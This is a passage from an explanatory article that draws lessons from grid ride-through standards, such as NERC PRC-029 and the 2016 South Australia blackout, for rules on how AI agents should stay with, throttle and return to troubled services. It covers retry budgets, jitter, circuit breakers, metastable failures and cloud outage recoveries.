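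A ninth farm, Mt Millar, lost about 65 MW for a different reason. Its turbines stopped delivering current during each dip and restored it slowly. Together, the nine farms lost 456 MW in less than seven seconds. High winds accounted for about 35 MW of that loss.

Power surged in from neighboring Victoria to replace the lost output. About 0.7 seconds after the last wind farm cut its output, protective equipment disconnected the main link between the states, and South Australia lost another 900 MW. Frequency then fell too fast for the automatic disconnection of customers to stop it, and 850,000 customers lost power. AEMO's simulations indicate that the link would have survived if the wind farms had kept their output, although AEMO could not rule out a blackout from a later event.

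Before the storm, the largest sudden loss of generation that AEMO was guarding against in the state was about 260 MW, from a group of wind farms at Lake Bonney. The farms with repeat limits formed a larger group, but AEMO did not know about the limits, which were missing from the computer models the wind farms had supplied. AEMO's checks before a farm connected to the grid also focused on single faults that were especially deep or slow to clear, while the faults during the storm were ordinary ones in quick succession.

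Some owners had never obtained approval for the settings. According to AER, Australia's energy regulator, AGL admitted that its subsidiaries had run four wind farms for more than three years without written approval for critical settings, and the Federal Court ordered them to pay 3.5 million Australian dollars. The owner of the Snowtown 2 wind farm made a similar admission to AER about its repeat limits. Piper Alderman's *Generator slapped with $1.1 million in penalties for failing to obtain approval* describes a third case, in which Pacific Hydro had used the turbines' factory settings. The judge found that, because the settings were unapproved, AEMO had made important decisions "on the basis of incomplete information".

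The limits protected the turbines, because riding through a dip strains mechanical parts and heats resistors that need time to cool. But many of the limits were lower than the hardware required. Soon after the blackout, the five farms with a limit of two dips raised it to at least six dips in two minutes, and the three with a limit of five raised it to 20. On March 3, 2017, three severe faults occurred within two seconds, and all the farms from the first group that were running rode through them. AEMO thought at least some of their turbines would probably have disconnected under the old settings.

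PRC-029-1 would probably have prohibited the withdrawals that the repeat limits caused in 2016. No ten-second period contained more than three dips, and each fault lasted at most 0.12 seconds, so a wind farm with the same voltage as Davenport would have spent at most 0.36 seconds below 0.50 per unit, well under the 1.2 seconds it would have had to tolerate.

### Limits over longer periods

A ten-second window doesn't count older dips, so a plant could experience four dips every ten seconds, or 48 in two minutes, and never be allowed to trip. Yet the wind turbines in South Australia had two-minute limits partly because heat builds up over longer periods.

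ESIG's slides raise this objection for plants that connect to the grid through certain direct-current links. During a fault, resistors in the link turn the plant's surplus energy into heat. PRC-029-1 in effect requires the resistors to do this in an unlimited number of ten-second windows. A revised version, PRC-029-2, would free such a plant from this requirement to repeat once the resistors reach their heat limit, provided that they can absorb the link's full power for at least two seconds. *August 2026 NERC Update* (Henry, 2026) reports that the revision passed its final ballot on August 7. The change is narrow because only two connections with these resistors are running or under construction in North America.

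The year after the blackout, AEMO (2017) also included repeated dips in a proposal for new Australian national rules. Western Australia has a separate grid, and its requirements for "multiple disturbances in quick succession" were still in draft in August 2026 (Government of Western Australia, *PSSR Standards Review Exposure Draft of ESM Amending Rules*, 2026).

Agents can also run out of a resource over a longer period, such as battery charge, a retry budget or time before a deadline. A rule for these agents would need a short time window for bursts of disturbance and a longer one that reflects how quickly they recover.

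### Quantities for AI agents

Agents have no single equivalent of voltage, so the quantity has to depend on the system they share:

| Quantity | Where it is useful | Who can measure it well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requests that fail | Cloud and payment services | The service's operator | Misses requests that never reach the service |
| Response time compared with normal | Cloud and payment services | The operator or the agent | A difficult request can also be slow |
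| Time since last contact | Robotaxis and other remotely supervised agents | The agent | Does not reveal which end has failed |
| Number of dark traffic signals in an area | Robotaxis | The city, the electric utility or the fleet's owner | Each car sees only nearby signals |

Engineers could express response time per unit, as they do voltage. If a service normally replies in 200 milliseconds, a reply after 600 milliseconds would be 3 per unit. One table could then cover services with very different normal speeds.

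Loss of contact is simpler because an agent either has a connection or does not, so its must-stay region needs only a minimum duration. A count of dark traffic signals is useful because a single agent cannot see how far an outage extends. To a car at an intersection, one broken signal looks much like a blackout across a third of the city, but only the blackout is likely to overwhelm the remote helpers.

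### Who measures, and whether to broadcast

Two parties can measure the same disturbance and get very different results. Suppose one in five requests to a service fails at random, and each agent's client library makes up to three attempts. The service's operator measures a failure rate of 20 percent. The agent's program receives an error only if all three attempts fail, which happens in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent, of calls. If a rule allowed withdrawal "above 10 percent" without specifying where failures are measured, the agent could withdraw by the operator's measurement but not by its own.

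The service's entry point, where requests arrive from outside, would make a good counterpart to the plant's main transformer, because the operator can average over far more requests there than any single agent makes. If 1,000 agents each make one call a second and 2 percent of calls fail at random, the operator sees 10,000 calls every ten seconds, and its measured failure rate will nearly always be between 1.5 and 2.5 percent. A single agent makes only ten calls in that time, so it will measure a failure rate of zero about 82 percent of the time and 10 percent or more otherwise.

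The operator could broadcast its reading every second so that agents do not have to rely on their own. This would be too slow for an inverter, which has to react within milliseconds, but many software agents can wait a few seconds. The reading would also help an agent tell whether the service has failed or only its own connection has.

However, a broadcast gives every agent the same input, so an error in it could make them all leave at once. Even an accurate broadcast can cause a rush, as the request counts did in the server experiment by Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari. A broadcast may also fail along with the service if both run on the same computers. An operator that loses business when agents leave also has a reason to understate the disturbance.

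One safeguard would be to let an agent leave only if the published reading is bad and its own calls are also failing. A false broadcast alone would then not drive away agents whose calls still work. The reading should travel by a separate route, and an independent monitor could check it. If the reading stops arriving, agents would need a fallback rule based on their own measurements.

### False alarms

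Suppose again that 1,000 agents each make one call a second, and 2 percent of calls fail even when the service is healthy. If an agent withdraws after one failure, there will be 1,000 × 0.02, or 20, false withdrawals a second. (This assumes that agents soon return, so the number of callers stays about the same.)

Requiring three failures in a row sharply reduces false withdrawals if failures are independent. The chance that three calls all fail is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 8 in a million. With 1,000 agents, that gives about 0.008 false withdrawals a second, or one every two minutes. But each agent takes two seconds longer to react to a real outage.

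The calculation does not hold when failures are correlated, for example when they come in runs. If half of all failures are immediately followed by another, the 20 failures a second form about ten runs, and a quarter of those runs contain at least three failures. That produces 2.5 false withdrawals a second, about 300 times as many as before, although the average failure rate is still 2 percent.

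Failures can also affect all agents at once. Suppose all calls fail during a random 2 percent of seconds. Three such seconds in a row will occur about once every 35 hours. The average is still 0.008 withdrawals a second, but now all 1,000 agents withdraw together.

An ordinary outage usually combines both patterns. A service that goes down for six seconds every five minutes also has a 2 percent failure rate, but under the three-failure rule, all 1,000 agents would leave during every outage. Requiring five failures would not prevent this, but requiring seven would, because the outage would end before the seventh failure. The waiting time must be longer than the disturbances that the service normally recovers from, a requirement that the Virginia data centers' three-dip counters did not meet.

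### A sample region for a payment service

Consider shopping agents that all use one payment service and can switch to another provider. The following region is an illustration, and none of its numbers come from a real service:

| Share of requests that fail | What the agent must do | Time before it may leave |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or less | Operate normally | No limit |
| Above 5% | Keep operating | 10 minutes |
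| Above 20% | Keep operating | 3 minutes |
| Above 50% | Keep operating | 60 seconds |
| Above 90% | May pause, but may not leave | 20 seconds |

The table needs some accompanying definitions:

- A request fails if it is valid but receives a server error or no answer within two seconds. A declined card does not count.
- The operator measures the failure share at the service's entry point over the past ten seconds and publishes it every second.
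- Times add up over any 15 minutes. Time above 90 percent also counts as time above 50, 20 and 5 percent.
- An agent may leave once the time in a row has run out, but only while the failure share is still above that row's level and the agent's own latest call has failed.
- An agent may also leave if the failure share rises above 20 percent more than four separate times in 15 minutes.
- If an agent receives neither a reading nor any reply from the service, it follows the "above 90%" row.

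An operator could base the times on its own records. If a failed server usually takes 15 seconds to restart, a 20-second minimum would cover most restarts. Because the published figure is a ten-second average, it takes about nine seconds to pass 90 percent in a sudden total outage. An agent would therefore have to stay for about 29 seconds in total.

### One incident, step by step

Suppose a database behind the payment service becomes overloaded, partly recovers and then fails again. The readings below change in steps to keep the arithmetic simple.

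| Minutes and seconds from start | Published failure share | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 to 0:40 | 30% | Must keep operating, with 40 of 180 seconds used |
| 0:40 to 0:52 | 95% | May pause, with 12 of 20 seconds used |
| 0:52 to 1:17 | 60% | Must keep operating, with 37 of 60 seconds used |
| 1:17 to 2:17 | 10% | Must keep operating, with 137 of 600 seconds used |
| 2:17 to 5:00 | 1% | Must operate normally |
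| 5:00 to 5:08 | 95% | May pause, with all 20 seconds used by the end |
| After 5:08 | 95% | May leave if its own latest call failed |

By 5:08, the two periods above 90 percent totaled 20 seconds, though neither had lasted that long on its own. If the clock had restarted after the first period, the agent would have had to wait until 5:20.

An agent that gives up after three failed attempts would have switched to the other provider much earlier. If 30 percent of attempts fail, independently of one another, 2.7 percent of calls fail three times in a row. At one call a second, about two-thirds of such agents would have switched within the first 40 seconds, possibly overloading the other provider.

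The sample region still gives every agent whose latest call has failed permission to leave at the same moment, 5:08. If developers program their agents to leave as soon as they are allowed, the agents will all leave at once, much like the inverters that all tripped at 57 hertz. The rule should therefore make 20 seconds the minimum wait and require each agent to add a random delay of, for example, up to a minute. If the service recovers during that minute, many of the agents will never have to switch.

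## Prescribing conduct during a disturbance and on return

An agent could obey a rule against disconnecting and still do nothing. Many Californian inverters did roughly that when they paused during the 2016 Blue Cut fault. NERC therefore added Requirement R2 to PRC-029-1, which covers what a plant does during a voltage disturbance and just afterward.

### Requirement R2

| Situation | What the plant must do |
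|---|---|
| Voltage in the range for normal operation | Deliver as much real power as before the disturbance, or as much as the sun or wind allows |
| Voltage outside that range but still in the must-stay region | Exchange as much current as it can to support voltage |
| Voltage below 0.10 per unit | The same, except that it may stop its current if it would otherwise trip |
| Voltage rises out of the permissive region after a pause | Restart its current within five cycles, or 83 milliseconds |
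| Voltage returns to the normal range | Restore its real power within 1.0 second |
| Throughout the recovery | Avoid pushing voltage above the limits in the ride-through table |

Real power does useful work, such as turning a motor, while reactive power helps to control voltage. An inverter can carry only a limited current, so during a voltage dip it may be unable to supply both in full. R2 gives reactive power priority by default when voltage is outside the normal range, but the grid's operators and planners can give priority to real power instead. Between 0.90 and 0.95 per unit, the plant may prioritize either one unless the operators and planners have specified which.

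R2 requires current instead of a fixed amount of power during a deep dip because power is voltage times current. At 0.40 per unit, an inverter that uses its full rated current for real power delivers only 40 percent of its rated output. If it uses 0.8 of its rated current for reactive power, 0.6 is left for real power, since the squares of the two shares add up to 1 (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Its real power then falls to 24 percent of its rated output.

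The ban on causing high voltage addresses a danger during recovery. A plant that is pushing voltage up during a fault has to reduce that support quickly once the fault clears, or it can drive voltage too high and trip neighboring plants.

### Closing the momentary-cessation loophole

Owners can no longer count a pause as riding through. Pausing during a voltage dip to 0.10 per unit or above is a violation even if nothing trips. The inverters that paused at Blue Cut took about two minutes to return to full output, but R2 allows one second.

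The one-second limit applies to the whole plant, so an owner whose plant-wide controller slowed the recovery, as some did after the Canyon 2 faults, would now be in violation. Under R2, a plant may return to a lower output if clouds have arrived, but not if some of its inverters have tripped.

Existing plants may still pause if they have documented hardware limits, and any plant may block its current to avoid tripping when non-fault switching on the grid makes the voltage phase jump by more than 25 degrees. Grid operators can also order a slower return. During a frequency disturbance, the plant's frequency controls govern the recovery, because adding power would do harm if the grid already had too much.

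### Failover that loses the conversation

Software can also stay connected without being useful. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot's model provider fails mid-conversation and a gateway, the software that passes requests to providers, switches to another one. Pandey and Singh both work for Metriqual, which runs such a gateway.

The test used 150 artificial conversations of 7 to 11 messages. The first message stated a fact, such as a preference for Thai food, and the last asked for that fact. An OpenAI model handled each conversation until the last message, when the test program simulated a failure and sent the request to an Anthropic model. The researchers ran the set five times with each of two methods, 100 conversations at a time, for 750 failovers per method.

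The second model recalled the fact in none of the 750 cases when the gateway forwarded only the last message, and in 744 when it forwarded the whole conversation. The first result was almost inevitable, because the test facts were arbitrary and the second model had no other way to learn them. But the gateway received a well-formed reply each time, so a monitor that checked only for replies would have counted every failover as a success.

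An early version of the test program had a worse fault. With 100 conversations running at once, it mixed up their histories, and only about 28 percent of the answers were right. Again, every request returned a success code. A conduct rule for agents therefore has to define useful work, as R2 does with real power, and the definition has to require more than a reply.

### Why demand should return slowly

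A solar plant that returns quickly supplies power the grid needs, whereas a software agent that does so adds load to a service that is still recovering. If the rule required such agents to stay connected and they all kept retrying at full speed, it could keep the service down. Agents that place demand on a system should therefore make fewer requests during the disturbance, then return to normal use gradually and at different times.

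The same applies to data centers. After the July 2026 event in Virginia, PJM ordered power plants to reduce output. If all 3,900 MW of load had then come back in one second, the surplus would have become a sudden shortage.

Some agents supply a service, such as offering to buy and sell shares, and should return quickly after a disturbance. Others both supply a service and place demand on other systems. A program that books travel for other agents, for example, relies on the airlines' systems to do so. It should answer its clients promptly, even if only to tell them to wait, and increase its calls to the airlines slowly.

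The service's spare capacity determines how quickly agents can safely return. If N agents each have one request waiting, and the service can take c more requests a second than it already receives, those requests must be spread over at least N/c seconds. With 1,000 agents and room for 50 extra requests a second, that is 20 seconds. Randomly timed requests arrive unevenly, so 30 seconds would be safer.

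### When an overload outlasts its cause

Returning too soon can be worse than waiting. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes services that stayed overloaded after the original problem had gone, because the overload kept producing more work. This is called a metastable failure. In a passage quoted by Brooker (2021), Bronson and colleagues argue that the feedback loop is the root cause, since many different triggers can start the same loop.

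*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. Its operator adds a cache of recent answers that handles 90 percent of requests, so the system can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache restarts empty, all 3,000 requests a second reach the database. They time out before their answers can refill the cache, so the overload continues.

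Retries create a similar loop. Suppose a service can handle 900 requests a second and normally receives 500, and each client retries up to twice. A fault halves its capacity for a minute, and a queue builds up. Replies now arrive after the clients have timed out, so each client sends all three attempts and the load rises to 1,500. When capacity returns to 900, the service is still overloaded and is processing requests that clients have already abandoned.

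Huang and colleagues give a formula for the load at which this cannot happen. If retries are the only source of extra work, the safe load is the service's normal capacity divided by the largest factor by which retries can multiply requests. If retries are unlimited, no load is safe. With two retries per request, the factor is 3, so the safe load here is 300. At a normal load of 250, three attempts per request would add up to 750, which is below the capacity of 900, so the service would recover as soon as the fault ended.

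Operators often run above the safe load because spare capacity is expensive. Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of incident reports and identified 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations, including at least four of Amazon Web Services' 15 major outages in a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Engineers ended more than half by shedding load, turning away some requests so that the service could finish others. The researchers treated load shedding as a sign of metastability when they chose incidents, which partly explains the second figure.

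An operator can find the safe load before an outage happens. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro et al., 2025) combines queueing theory, simulation and small working imitations of a service to predict when the service is vulnerable.

### Backoff and jitter

Exponential backoff needs a first wait, d, and a longest wait, m. After failed attempt number a, counting from zero, the agent waits

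min(m, d × 2^a)

With d = 1 second and m = 30 seconds, the waits are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 30 seconds each time. Agents that fail together would still retry together, so the waits also need random variation, called jitter. One method adds a random amount to each wait, such as up to one second. Another, called full jitter, picks the whole wait at random between zero and the backoff value. After the fifth failure, adding up to one second widens the spread of the agents' next attempts by one second, while full jitter widens it by 16 seconds.

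Pandey and Singh tried Google's Gemini as a fallback, using a free account that allowed 15 requests a minute. When the main provider failed, 100 conversations switched to Gemini at once, and each retried exactly two seconds after every rejection. Each conversation was therefore making 30 requests a minute, for a total of 3,000, or 200 times the limit. The requests kept arriving in waves until the gateway ran out of network connections and crashed.

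In *Failure Atlas*, a catalog of five failures in such gateways, Pandey and Singh (2026) also report a retry storm that began with a brief server error and made a quarter of requests fail permanently. To reproduce the problem, they ran 100 simulated callers against a mock provider with the limit of 15, first with fixed waits between retries and then with backoff and jitter. They conclude in *ContinuityBench* that backoff with jitter is "necessary and sufficient" to stop a retry storm.

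Jitter alone could not have fixed the Gemini case, because it would have turned waves of 100 requests into a steady 50 a second, which is still 3,000 a minute. Jitter works when the service can handle all the requests if they are spread out, but not if they arrive at the same time.

Backoff reduces the total, but not by enough. The researchers' formula was min(30, 2^a + a random number between 0 and 1), with up to five attempts. If each rejection is immediate, the fifth attempt comes 15 to 19 seconds after the first. In that time the provider accepts 15 requests, or 30 if its one-minute count resets, so at least 70 of the 100 callers have no request accepted. If they kept trying every 30 seconds instead of giving up, 100 callers would send 200 requests a minute, about 13 times the limit.

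The 750 successful failovers do not contradict this, because Pandey and Singh had dropped Gemini for those runs and used only the Anthropic model, whose limits were evidently high enough. Backoff with jitter kept the gateway from crashing but could not add capacity.

At 15 a minute, 100 single requests take at least 6 minutes and 40 seconds. The provider or gateway would have to queue callers and tell each one when to return, or find another fallback.

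The formula also has a small flaw. Once 2^a passes 30, the cap removes the jitter and every caller waits exactly 30 seconds. Earlier random waits would keep the callers a few seconds apart, but applying the cap before the jitter is better.

### Retry budgets and layers

A limit of two retries per request still allows the load to triple when everything fails. A retry budget instead limits retries as a share of all requests. It can work like this:

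1. The agent starts with a small balance, for example 10 tokens, which is also the maximum.
2. Each new request adds 0.1 token.
3. Each retry costs one token.
4. If the agent has less than one token, it doesn't retry.

In ordinary operation, a few scattered failures use little of the agent's retry balance, so it can retry them all. In a long outage, the starting balance runs out and retries settle at 10 percent of new requests. At 1,000 new requests a second, the service then receives 1,100 requests a second instead of 3,000. Under the formula from Huang and colleagues, this raises the safe load from 33 percent of capacity to about 91 percent.

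Budgets matter even more when several layers of software retry, because the attempts multiply. If an agent's framework makes three attempts, and the gateway and client library beneath it each make three for each attempt by the layer above, one step of the agent's task can produce 27 calls to the failing service. An article in ACM Queue describes such a stack in data centers, where a file system depends on a coordination service that depends on the internet's address system, and each has its own timeouts and retries.

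A language model can add another layer of retries by calling a failed tool again. Two such retries would bring the total to 81 calls. No setting in the client library limits the model's retries, so the rule has to cover the agent's whole task.

The simplest remedy is to let only one layer retry and have the others pass the error upward. If that is impractical, a 10 percent retry budget at each of three layers limits the long-run total to 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1, or about 1.33 calls per step.

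### The half-open circuit breaker

Budgets limit retries, but an agent with an empty budget still sends every new request to a service that may be down. Pandey and Singh recommend a shared circuit breaker at the gateway for this reason. A breaker has three states:

1. **Closed.** Requests pass normally. The breaker keeps a record of the last 20 and opens if at least half of them failed.
2. **Open.** The breaker refuses every request without contacting the service. After a set time, such as 30 seconds, it becomes half-open.
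3. **Half-open.** The breaker lets one trial request through. It closes if the trial succeeds and opens again if it fails.

The numbers are examples. The half-open state is the weak point because breakers that opened at the same time also send their trial requests, and then their full load, at the same time.

Adding a random amount to each breaker's waiting time and splitting the half-open state into several steps can reduce the risk. For example, after three successful trials the breaker could let through 10 percent of requests, then 25, 50 and 100 percent, pausing at each step to check for failures. If the service relapsed, the breaker would open again and double its waiting time. A service that can handle only half its normal load would then fail at a late step, after serving many requests, instead of collapsing under the full load at once.

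### Recovery from large cloud outages

Two outages in 2025 show that returning to normal service can be much harder than fixing the original fault. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Ventrata, whose online checkout depended on Google Cloud, reproduces Google's report on the first outage.

On June 12, 2025, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy change with blank fields reached Google's data centers worldwide within seconds. It crashed Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to Google Cloud is allowed. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40.

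Smaller regions recovered first. In the largest ones, including Iowa, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once, without randomized exponential backoff, that they overloaded the database they all read from. Engineers had to slow the restarts and send some of the traffic to other databases, and full recovery in Iowa took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

Google promised to check that its systems use randomized backoff. It also plans to let requests through when a Service Control check fails, so that a Service Control failure no longer blocks the services that depend on it. According to the report, Google's first public notice came about an hour late because the status page was down too, so agents cannot count on the operator to tell them when to slow down.

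The second outage began with DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services use. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two automatic programs interfered with each other and erased the database's network address in northern Virginia. The longest delay came afterward, in EC2, which rents out virtual servers:

| Pacific time, October 19–20, 2025 | What happened |
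|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB becomes unreachable |
| 2:25 a.m. | Its address works again, but EC2 cannot start new servers |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit incoming work and restart parts of EC2's control system |
| 5:28 a.m. | New servers start again, but many lack network settings |
| 10:36 a.m. | Network settings catch up |
| 11:23 a.m. | Engineers begin to relax the limits |
| 1:50 p.m. | EC2 returns to normal |

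EC2's control system has to renew a lease, a kind of temporary registration, with each physical machine every few minutes. Many leases expired while the database was down. When the database came back, the control system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that renewals timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it fits the definition of a metastable failure. The database was unreachable for 2 hours and 37 minutes, and EC2 took another 11 hours and 25 minutes to recover.

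AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Its engineers eventually reduced the load, cleared the queues and let work back in gradually. In Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on request, they held back background jobs so that requests that someone was waiting on could go first. AWS now plans to limit incoming work based on the length of the queue.

Automatic failover also worsened the disruption. Some new servers joined the network before their settings arrived, so they failed health checks, which regularly test whether a machine is working. Load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, then removed healthy capacity. Engineers turned off automatic failover at 9:36 a.m., and AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove.

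Google Cloud (2026) planned its return after a more recent disturbance, a power failure in London on October 20, 2026. Electricity was back in the data halls by 8:20 a.m. local time, but engineers first let the storage systems repair themselves and held back services that would have slowed the repair. They began readmitting traffic in stages at 11:45 and had the main services fully available at 12:11. The accumulated jobs cleared without a second collapse, though a faster return might also have worked.

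### A sample conduct clause for the payment service

The sample region for shopping agents sets how long each agent must stay with a troubled payment service. The following clause specifies what the agent does during that time. Its numbers are also only illustrative.

| Share of requests that fail | What the agent keeps doing | What it puts off | Most requests it may send |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or less | Everything | Nothing | Normal rate |
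| Above 5% | Everything a customer is waiting for | Spending reports and old receipts | 80% of normal |
| Above 20% | Purchases, refunds and checks on earlier payments | Also subscription renewals not due that day | 50% of normal |
| Above 50% | Urgent purchases and checks on earlier payments | Also refunds and other purchases | 20% of normal |
| Above 90% | One trial request about every 30 seconds, if it pauses | Everything else | Trials only during a pause |

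The agent has to do the work in the second column and stay within the limit in the last column. If it sent nothing at a failure share of 60 percent, it would violate the requirement, like an inverter that pauses at 0.40 per unit. Customers still need to pay for urgent purchases, and the operator needs some real traffic to judge whether a repair has worked.

While the disturbance lasts, four rules apply to each payment:

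- Only one layer of the agent's software may retry, with a budget of 10 percent and full jitter on waits that double from 1 to 30 seconds.
- Retries count toward the limits in the table.
- Every attempt at the same payment carries the same reference number, so that the service can recognize a duplicate and charge the customer once.
- The agent tells the customer that a payment is waiting, and asks again before sending it if ten minutes have passed or the price has changed.

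Agents need separate rules for returning to their normal rate because a falling failure share may only mean that they are requesting less. If they all returned at the first good reading, they could overload the service again. Each agent therefore waits until the reading has stayed at 5 percent or below for 30 seconds, adds a random delay of up to a minute, and then raises its rate by a tenth of normal every ten seconds. If the reading gets worse, the agent immediately drops back to the limit for that row.

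Agents should send postponed work last, and only as their limits and the service's spare capacity allow. Suppose 1,000 agents each normally send one request a second to a service that can handle 1,250. A 20-second pause leaves up to 20,000 requests waiting. If the agents sent all of these in one second on top of normal traffic, the service would receive 21,000 requests, about 17 times its capacity. It has room for only 250 extra requests a second, so clearing all 20,000 would take at least 80 seconds.

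An agent that has already switched to another provider has no reason to return quickly. It completes each payment with the provider it started with, stays with the substitute until the original service has worked normally for ten minutes, and then switches back at a random time within the next half hour.

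## Deciding when an agent may or must leave

Under the sample payment rule, an agent may switch to another provider only after a set time. If an attacker has taken control of the agent, the damage grows with every second it waits. A duty to stay therefore needs exceptions that an agent can use at any moment, but they must be narrow enough not to apply in every disturbance.

The grid standard PRC-029-1 makes exceptions for any plant, but only during particular events. It also has exemptions that apply at all times to particular existing plants whose hardware cannot meet part of the standard.

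### The four exceptions in Requirement R1

FERC says R1's exceptions exist to protect hardware from damage. In an earlier order, quoted in ESIG (2026), FERC told NERC to permit tripping only to protect a plant's equipment, in situations like those where internal faults cause conventional generators to trip. Avoiding a financial loss is not a valid reason to leave.

| When a plant may leave | Damage this prevents | What the owner has to show |
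|---|---|---|
| It has to disconnect to clear a fault | Current that feeds a short circuit can burn equipment and injure people | Recordings of the event |
| Voltage passes an accepted hardware limit | Insulation or electronic switches can break down | Recordings, and acceptance of the limit under Requirement R4 |
| Switching on the grid, without a fault, makes the voltage phase jump by more than 25 degrees | A surge of current can destroy the inverter's switches | Recordings of the jump, and a document from a grid operator or planner confirming the switching |
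| Volts per hertz exceed 1.1 per unit for over 45 seconds, or 1.18 for over 2 seconds | The transformer's core can overheat | Recordings of voltage and frequency |

The owner has to prove that an exception applied. For a phase jump, NERC also requires confirmation from a second party, because a plant's own recordings may not reveal what caused the jump.

A phase jump is dangerous because it briefly puts the inverter out of step with the grid. A 25-degree jump creates a voltage difference between them of about 43 percent of normal voltage. If a 20 percent difference is enough to drive the inverter's full rated current through the equipment between them, the jump could drive more than twice that current until the controls adjust.

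Faults also cause phase jumps, so an exception for every large jump would have excused many of the trips that led to the standard. The 0.9-millisecond jump that can make a normal cycle look like 57 hertz is about 19 degrees. If a jump of that size had caused a trip at Blue Cut, R1 would not excuse the trip, because the jump is too small and a fault caused it.

The volts-per-hertz exception protects transformers, whose cores carry more magnetic flux when voltage is high or frequency is low. At a voltage of 1.08 per unit and a frequency of 58.5 hertz, the ratio is about 1.11. R1 then allows a plant to disconnect after 45 seconds, although the voltage table alone would require it to stay connected for 30 minutes.

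However, Requirement R3, which covers frequency, requires the plant to stay for 299 seconds at 58.5 hertz and has no volts-per-hertz exception. The New York State Reliability Council (NYSRC) pointed out to FERC that the problem is broader, because R3, read literally, requires a plant to ride through any voltage, even zero, as long as frequency stays within range. FERC approved the text but encouraged NERC to consider a correction. A rule for agents can avoid the problem by stating once that its rules for leaving override every duty to stay.

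### Exemptions for existing hardware

Under Requirement R4, the owner of an existing plant can obtain an exemption if its hardware cannot meet part of R1, R2 or R3. The owner has to provide documents that identify the hardware, state what it can withstand, and show that new software or settings would not solve the problem. These are due by October 1, 2027, 12 months after the standard's effective date. The exemption ends when the owner replaces the hardware.

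An exemption covers only the part of a requirement that the hardware cannot meet. A turbine that can tolerate a voltage of 0.40 per unit for only 0.8 seconds, instead of the required 1.2, still has to stay connected for those 0.8 seconds and meet every other part of the standard.

One weakness in the check on these claims is that the enforcement authority accepts an exemption after verifying only that the owner has supplied all the required information. Grid operators and planners also receive copies and can ask for more, but the manufacturer can share its trade secrets only with the enforcement authority.

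The ban on exemptions for software limits has also caused difficulty. In ESIG's *6.4.2026 i2X FIRST Meeting 1 QA Recap* (2026), the team revising the standard agrees that these limits are critical and hard to fix, but says that allowing exemptions would take a new proposal. ReliabilityFirst told companies in September 2026 that NERC had issued guidance on leniency for owners who miss the design deadlines because of a shortage of qualified manufacturers and vendors, which in practice gives some owners more time.

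Most AI agents are software, so a hardware-only exemption would cover very few of them. That is usually reasonable because developers can update software remotely. But a developer may have gone out of business, or an agent may depend on a model its owner cannot change. An exemption for such an agent should have an expiry date, since its owner may otherwise never replace the part that causes the problem.

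### The dispute over offshore wind and projects already ordered

Ørsted, a Danish offshore wind developer, asked FERC to send PRC-029-1 back to NERC. One objection concerned choppers, the resistors that absorb surplus energy in some wind farms' direct-current links during a fault. Invenergy, another developer, said a chopper can absorb this energy for about two seconds before the link has to trip. Ørsted said the chopper could then take 30 minutes to five hours to cool, and that manufacturers would need at least seven years to supply equipment that met the standard.

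Ørsted also objected that R4 covers only plants in service by the standard's effective date. Developers order equipment years before a plant enters service, and a forced redesign could make a project uneconomic. A group of clean energy associations cited a 600 MW wind farm in Oklahoma that faced a delay of up to two years and $551 million in extra costs. The group counted 22.1 GW of unfinished projects that could not fully comply. It argued that the standard, which is meant to make the grid more reliable, could leave it short of power if developers canceled enough of these projects.

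The Louisiana Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, thought the exemptions were already too generous. It argued that they favored the owners of old plants at the expense of reliability, and that operators would have to plan for an unknown number of plants disconnecting in unexpected ways. It wanted to cut the period for requests from 12 months to six.

FERC approved the standard in July 2025 without making either change. It replied to Louisiana that operators would receive the exemption documents, so they would know which plants might disconnect and how. It found too little evidence to decide on new exemptions for choppers or ordered projects, and told NERC to study both within a year. It also warned that too many exemptions could defeat the purpose of the standard.

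Louisiana was right that the effect will stay unknown for years, because NERC's report on the exemptions isn't due until about April 2029, 18 months after the request period ends. The associations said that exempt plants could still ride through the kinds of disturbances that had prompted the rule. If so, exempting even a large amount of capacity might do little harm. But the associations' members own such plants, and nobody can check the claim until the exemptions are on file.

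### What PRC-029-2 changes

In its revision, NERC grants much of what Ørsted wanted. It relaxes the repeat requirement for choppers, but the owner and the grid's planners and operators have to agree on operating measures.

Stradford (2026) sets out two conditions under which a project that enters service after October 1, 2026 could get a hardware exemption. The developer must have signed a grid connection agreement by that date and the contract for the limiting equipment before September 1, 2025. The second cutoff comes just after FERC's order took effect, so it excludes developers who already knew the rule when they bought unsuitable equipment.

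The revision also makes exemptions easier to document. Owners could support an exemption with a manufacturer's document, a written engineering analysis, test results, or operating data with an analysis. This helps owners whose equipment manufacturers no longer exist.

But some exemptions may last longer. The drafting team's slides, which ESIG published, define the limiting hardware as an "integrated system". If no suitable converter fits an old wind turbine, the exemption covers the whole turbine, including the tower and foundation. If the owner installs compliant converters in a tenth of the turbines, the plant as a whole stays exempt. FERC had asked for a provision to end exemptions once suitable technology is available.

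The revision won 88.12 percent approval in a July 2026 ballot, according to NYSRC's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026), although NYSRC voted against it. The drafting team had hoped the revision would take effect with PRC-029-1 on October 1, but as of September 1, ReliabilityFirst's list of upcoming standards included only the original version. Until FERC approves the revision, a plant ordered in 2024 that enters service in 2027 cannot get an exemption.

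### Exits for an AI agent

Each exception in R1 names a measurable condition in which staying could do serious damage. AI agents need three exits of this kind, for harm to people, compromise and irreversible loss. They also need a fourth, a human stop instruction, which should not depend on any measurement. The examples below are illustrations:

| Exit | Shopping agent | Robotaxi | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
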